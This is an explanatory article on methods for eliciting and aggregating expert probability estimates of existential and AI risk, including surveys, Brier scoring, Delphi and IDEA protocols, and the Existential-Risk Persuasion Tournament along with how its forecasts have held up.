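Losing control of AI systems is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. Yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the conjunction fallacy would produce this pattern. Respondents also tend to give round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

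Among the 1,321 people who answered the first version, the mean was 16.2%, more than three times the median. Which of the two to use depends on what the figure is for. The median describes a typical respondent and is not affected by how high the highest answers are. Someone who thought each respondent equally likely to be right would use the mean, because a one in ten chance that the risk is 90% adds 9 percentage points to the overall estimate.

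Alexey Turchin, a writer on catastrophic risk whom Beard and colleagues cite, objected to medians on similar grounds when discussing forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) will arrive. Someone who prepares for the median date will be too late in half of all cases, even if the forecasts are well calibrated. Turchin wanted safety planning to concentrate on the earliest possible date and to define a "minimum acceptable level of AI risk". This is sensible for a planner, but taken literally it lets the most extreme respondent set the date, and a survey of thousands will nearly always include someone who expects the event at once. Using a low percentile, such as the date by which arrival has a 10% probability, would keep most of the caution without that problem.

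Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covered the 2023 results alongside criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and whose members increasingly worry about AI. Critics told the magazine that speculation about the future distracts from harms AI already causes. This argument is about priorities and doesn't show that the answers were too high. The response rate is a more serious weakness. When fewer than half of a group reply, the median for the whole group could in principle lie anywhere, because the people who didn't reply outnumber those who did. Grace defended the surveys in an October 2025 *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the research group that runs them. She blamed some of the misunderstandings on the terse description of the 2022 round, and wrote that results from a 2024 round were coming soon.

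The choice of whom to ask can matter more than the wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, with a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. People who go to an event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already, though part of the difference from the 2023 results may come from changes to the question, the use of ranges instead of free answers, and more than two years of progress in AI.

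AI researchers are a less self-selected group, but they may not be experts on this question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey, found that many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. The jury theorem applies only if voters are right more often than not, and skill at building AI systems does not guarantee that researchers will be right that often about how those systems will affect humanity's survival.

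Newer surveys have not replaced the 2023 figures. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, but this is a policy preference rather than a probability estimate. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the 2023 survey's question to 241 language models from 33 developers and still used that survey as the human benchmark. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates. Such models learn from much of the same text, which probably includes reports of the researchers' answers, so their estimates provide far less evidence than 241 independent judgements would.

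### Percentages or odds

The largest known effect of wording came from a survey of the public, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in addition to a forecasting tournament for experts. Some respondents gave the chance of extinction as a percentage and others as odds, such as "1 in 1,000". In a comment under the institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*, a reader noted that asking for odds had lowered the estimates by six orders of magnitude, a reduction that would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

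The reader thought this was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number or scale comes to mind first. People mostly see percentages used for things like elections, where the chances are between 5% and 95%, and long odds used for lotteries. Someone who believes that extinction is possible but very unlikely might therefore write "1%" on one form and "1 in a million" on the other. Another reader suspected the examples given with the odds question, because reading about several extremely rare events could have lowered respondents' answers whatever the format. He proposed a new experiment with more ordinary examples, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

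An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already held considered views and the professional forecasters were used to probabilities. The first reader agreed, but pointed out that a much weaker effect would still be enormous. If odds lowered AI researchers' estimates by only three orders of magnitude, their median of 5% would become 1 in 20,000.

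## Structured elicitation: weighting, training and discussion

A plain average gives the best-informed and worst-informed respondents the same influence and uses their answers as given. Weighted aggregation changes how much influence each respondent has, and enhanced solicitation tries to improve the answers.

### Giving some experts more weight

In Roger Cooke's "classical" method, the experts first answer calibration questions whose answers the organiser knows or can soon find out. Those who come closest get the largest weights. Suppose three experts put a risk at 2%, 10% and 40%, and their calibration results give them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted average is 8.2%, while a plain average would be 17.3%.

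This only helps if the test measures the skill that the real question requires. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. One could instead check how well AI researchers predict next year's milestones, but Beard and colleagues saw no obvious way to find out how success at predicting short-term trends relates to success at predicting long-term ones.

Peer ratings avoid the need for test questions, but they measure standing in a field, and people may rate highly those who agree with them. Another option is to give more weight to experts whose answers are consistent. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked experts how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels, then asked some of them again two years later without letting them consult their first answers. An expert whose answer changed may have been guessing, but may also have learned something in the meantime. Weighting by consistency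 would penalise the expert in either case, and would favour experts who ignored new research.

The best-known attempt to find good forecasters is the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. It had more than 2,000 people forecast world events, and some of them did consistently well whatever the subject, beating even domain experts and professional intelligence analysts. Tetlock called them superforecasters. He thought they shared certain traits, such as caution about their own beliefs and curiosity about the facts, but the project identified them by their record, which it measured with the Brier score:

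Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. (Some projects add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score.) Lower scores are better, so Beard and colleagues made a slip when they wrote that the project gave more weight to people with the highest Brier scores. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives a score of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters, about a quarter lower than the 0.195 for those of regular forecasters.

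The score works much less well for rare events. If the true probability is p, the score a forecaster can expect is

(f − p)² + p × (1 − p)

With a true probability of 1%, a forecast of 1% has an expected score of 0.0099 and a forecast of 5% has one of 0.0115. Overstating the risk fivefold worsens the expected score by only 0.0016. Even over 100 independent questions like this, the forecaster who said 5% would tie or win about 8% of the time. Extinction is a single question. If humanity survives, a forecast of 0% will get the best score, and if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

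Superforecasters also did significantly worse when forecasting more than 12 months ahead. Beard and colleagues could not tell whether this was a limit of these people or of long-range prediction in general. In either case, their forecasting record is a poor basis for weighting opinions about 2100.

### Training people and questioning them

Enhanced solicitation can include preparing people before asking them for estimates. The Good Judgment Project found that people without a superforecaster's traits could acquire them through training in probability, teamwork and regular feedback. Training corrected some biases. Team members shared information and had to justify their estimates to one another, while feedback gave people a past score to beat.

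Assembling the elite team took four years, but Beard and colleagues cite evidence that a single hour of training in probabilistic reasoning noticeably improves accuracy. A small research group could manage that much training, and it could also hire existing superforecasters, as the grant-maker Open Philanthropy did to estimate the probability of nuclear war.

The way an interviewer asks the question also matters. In unpublished work from 2018, David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts about a natural disease that kills a billion people. They had little practice thinking about probabilities, and many disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim pointed out that other natural events could be catastrophic and challenged them to name a fundamental reason a disease could not. He then had them work out what properties such a disease would need.

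This produced useful estimates and a reasonable degree of consensus. One expert still called the event impossible, but now gave the reason that public health measures would always be enough to stop it. That is more useful than a flat refusal because other people can examine it. The experts would not let Manheim quote them, because they thought even discussing such extreme events could damage their reputations.

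Manheim's method may push estimates up, because the interviewer argues that an event is possible and then asks for a detailed scenario, which invites the conjunction fallacy. A second interviewer could begin with the reasons why large pandemics burn out, and comparing the two sets of estimates would show how much the questioning affected the answers.

### Delphi and IDEA

Other methods begin after the experts have given their first answers. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a recent variant that existential risk researchers helped create.

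| Step | Delphi technique | IDEA protocol |
|---|---|---|
| First round | Each expert answers alone and gives reasons | Each expert studies the evidence and answers alone |
| Between rounds | A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of answers and reasons, and outliers must justify theirs | Experts see the other estimates and argue about them directly |
| Second round | Experts revise their answers, ideally moving closer together | Experts revise their answers privately |
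| End | Further rounds if needed, in the hope of consensus | The facilitator averages the final answers, however far apart they are |

Delphi's anonymity protects junior experts from senior ones, but it slows real argument. IDEA allows a proper discussion and relies on the private final answer to limit social pressure. In its standard question format, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. Someone might answer 3%, 1%, 10% and 80%. The extra steps are meant to reduce overconfidence.

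Beard and colleagues list several faults in these methods. Whoever selects the experts can largely determine the result. Some participants will soften their views to preserve agreement, and a drive for consensus can erase cultural or disciplinary differences worth keeping. People also differ in their willingness to change their minds, which gives stubborn participants extra influence. Suppose four experts say 1% and a fifth says 20%, for an average of 4.8%. If nobody learns anything new about the risk, but the four move halfway to the group average in each round while the fifth never moves, the average rises to 6.3% and then 7.7%.

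Discussion can also widen disagreement, because participants may come to identify with opposing camps and move towards the most extreme views in the group. A facilitator should therefore publish the first-round answers beside the final ones.

Prediction markets replace discussion with betting, and the price reflects the traders' combined estimate. Nobody would be left to pay or collect on a bet on extinction, so traders can profit only by pushing the price towards zero. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that Beard and colleagues count as a market, asks its users to answer its extinction question "in good faith". One proposed alternative is a market for places in survival shelters, and another is betting on near misses, such as a large asteroid passing inside the Moon's orbit.

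### Where the authors wanted these methods

Beard and colleagues suggested using Delphi or IDEA in any update of Pamlin and Armstrong's report for the Global Challenges Foundation. That report had combined a literature review, workshops and individual judgements, but had no repeated rounds of estimation. They also suggested using either method for AI, where they hoped for a more rigorous view of a controversial subject.

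Beard, Rowe and Fox rejected Tonn and Stiefel's plan to show one panel the results of every method because it could introduce new bias, as well as blurring the results and adding work. When a model and a survey disagree, researchers have a reason to look for the mistake. Once a panel has combined both into one holistic figure, the disagreement is harder to see, and any conformity within the panel affects the whole result. Publishing the separate results alongside the panel's figure would answer most of the objection, apart from the extra work.

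### The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a large trial of structured elicitation from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Participants first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups. Later they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate. Participants gave new individual forecasts after each stage.

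Nobody could pay them for accuracy about 2100, so the Forecasting Research Institute offered bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting what other participants would say. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (roughly 800 million deaths or more) | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
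| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Discussion hardly narrowed these gaps. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

Participants who commented on the announcement offered some practical explanations. They had debated in written comment threads, and one remembered waiting more than a week for a reply and knowing teammates only as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. That would fit Beard and colleagues' warning about polarisation, since the organisers had grouped similar participants together before mixing them. Another gave the dropout rates as 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Selection may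 matter too, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The experts' 3% for AI is close to the 5% that researchers typically give in simple surveys. The choice of participants made a much larger difference, since the experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters'. Averaging the two groups would hide this difference, so anyone who quotes the tournament should give both figures.

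The organisers also found that people who were better at predicting other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. This is a weak reason to prefer the lower figures, because someone can accurately predict a group's views even when the group is wrong.

### How the forecasts have held up

By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were about equally accurate, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of all forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over a typical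 individual, which is good evidence for averaging on questions of this kind.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. One outcome was the gold-medal performance that AI systems achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. For example, the experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

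These results also bear on Beard and colleagues' doubts about weighting. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk, so giving the most accurate people more weight would have done little to settle the dispute. The test is limited because there were only 38 questions, and many concerned unlikely events that did not happen, which barely separate good forecasters from careless ones. More questions will resolve in 2030.

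The pattern for AI has continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about advanced AI, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he still forecast a score of only 32% on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September.

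In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, this happened in September 2026.

Superforecasters who put the risk from AI low because powerful AI seemed distant now have a reason to raise their estimates. When asked to assume that human-level or transformative AI would arrive by 2070, the tournament's superforecasters more than quadrupled their probability of extinction by AI, to about 1%. That is still only a third of the experts' figure, so the two groups must also have disagreed about what such AI would do. Todd's scoring covers capabilities, revenue and use, so it provides little evidence about that disagreement. He and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

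### Structured studies of AI risk

Researchers have since applied IDEA and Delphi to AI, but to outcomes much less severe than extinction. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used IDEA to estimate how much a language model would help a cybercrime group create malware. They told the experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without a model. They then presented five hacking puzzles of increasing difficulty and asked, for each one, how likely the group would be to succeed if that puzzle were the hardest the model could solve.

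The experts worked in two groups. For each puzzle they had seven and a half minutes to read and make a first estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise. Seven people answered throughout, but the researchers discarded answers from two who had misunderstood the question. The remaining five gave these estimates for the fourth puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours:

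| Expert | First estimate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, expert 1 | 55% | 60% |
| Group A, expert 3 | 40% | 55% |
| Group A, expert 4 | 60% | 60% |
| Group B, expert 5 | 35% | 33% |
| Group B, expert 7 | 32% | 33% |

Agreement grew within each group, while the gap between the group averages widened from about 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A had come to believe that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them greatly. Group B thought that neat puzzles are a poor guide to the messy work of building real malware. With only one group, the researchers could have mistaken its view for an expert consensus. Five people are too few to prove that discussion caused the split, but running at least two separate groups is an easy precaution.

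Discussion did help with misunderstandings. On the first and easiest puzzle, one expert began at 75%, far above everyone else, and came down to 30%.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a larger IDEA study. For one ransomware scenario with ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability, each expert had to supply 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. Over two rounds, this took weeks or months.

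The largest of these studies is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a three-round Delphi by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. For each of 24 AI risks within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Between rounds they saw charts of everyone's answers and read the anonymous reasons for them.

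The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 AI risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody took further measures against them. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. It fell to 12% if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

These numbers are far higher than the tournament's forecasts for 2030, but a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, whereas the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. The experts may also have been unusually worried, since many had volunteered and they rated only the risks they specialised in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also found that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, the part of the distribution that matters most for studying existential risk.

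AI may soon make structured elicitation much cheaper. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems in a contest, but by too little to rule out chance. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) explores using language models as the expert panel.

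A panel of models could answer Murray and colleagues' questions in minutes and repeat the exercise with many separate groups. It would have the same difficulty with extinction as human superforecasters, because its record also comes from questions with known answers. Alexander says researchers still need to find out how much the models' skill declines on less traditional questions.
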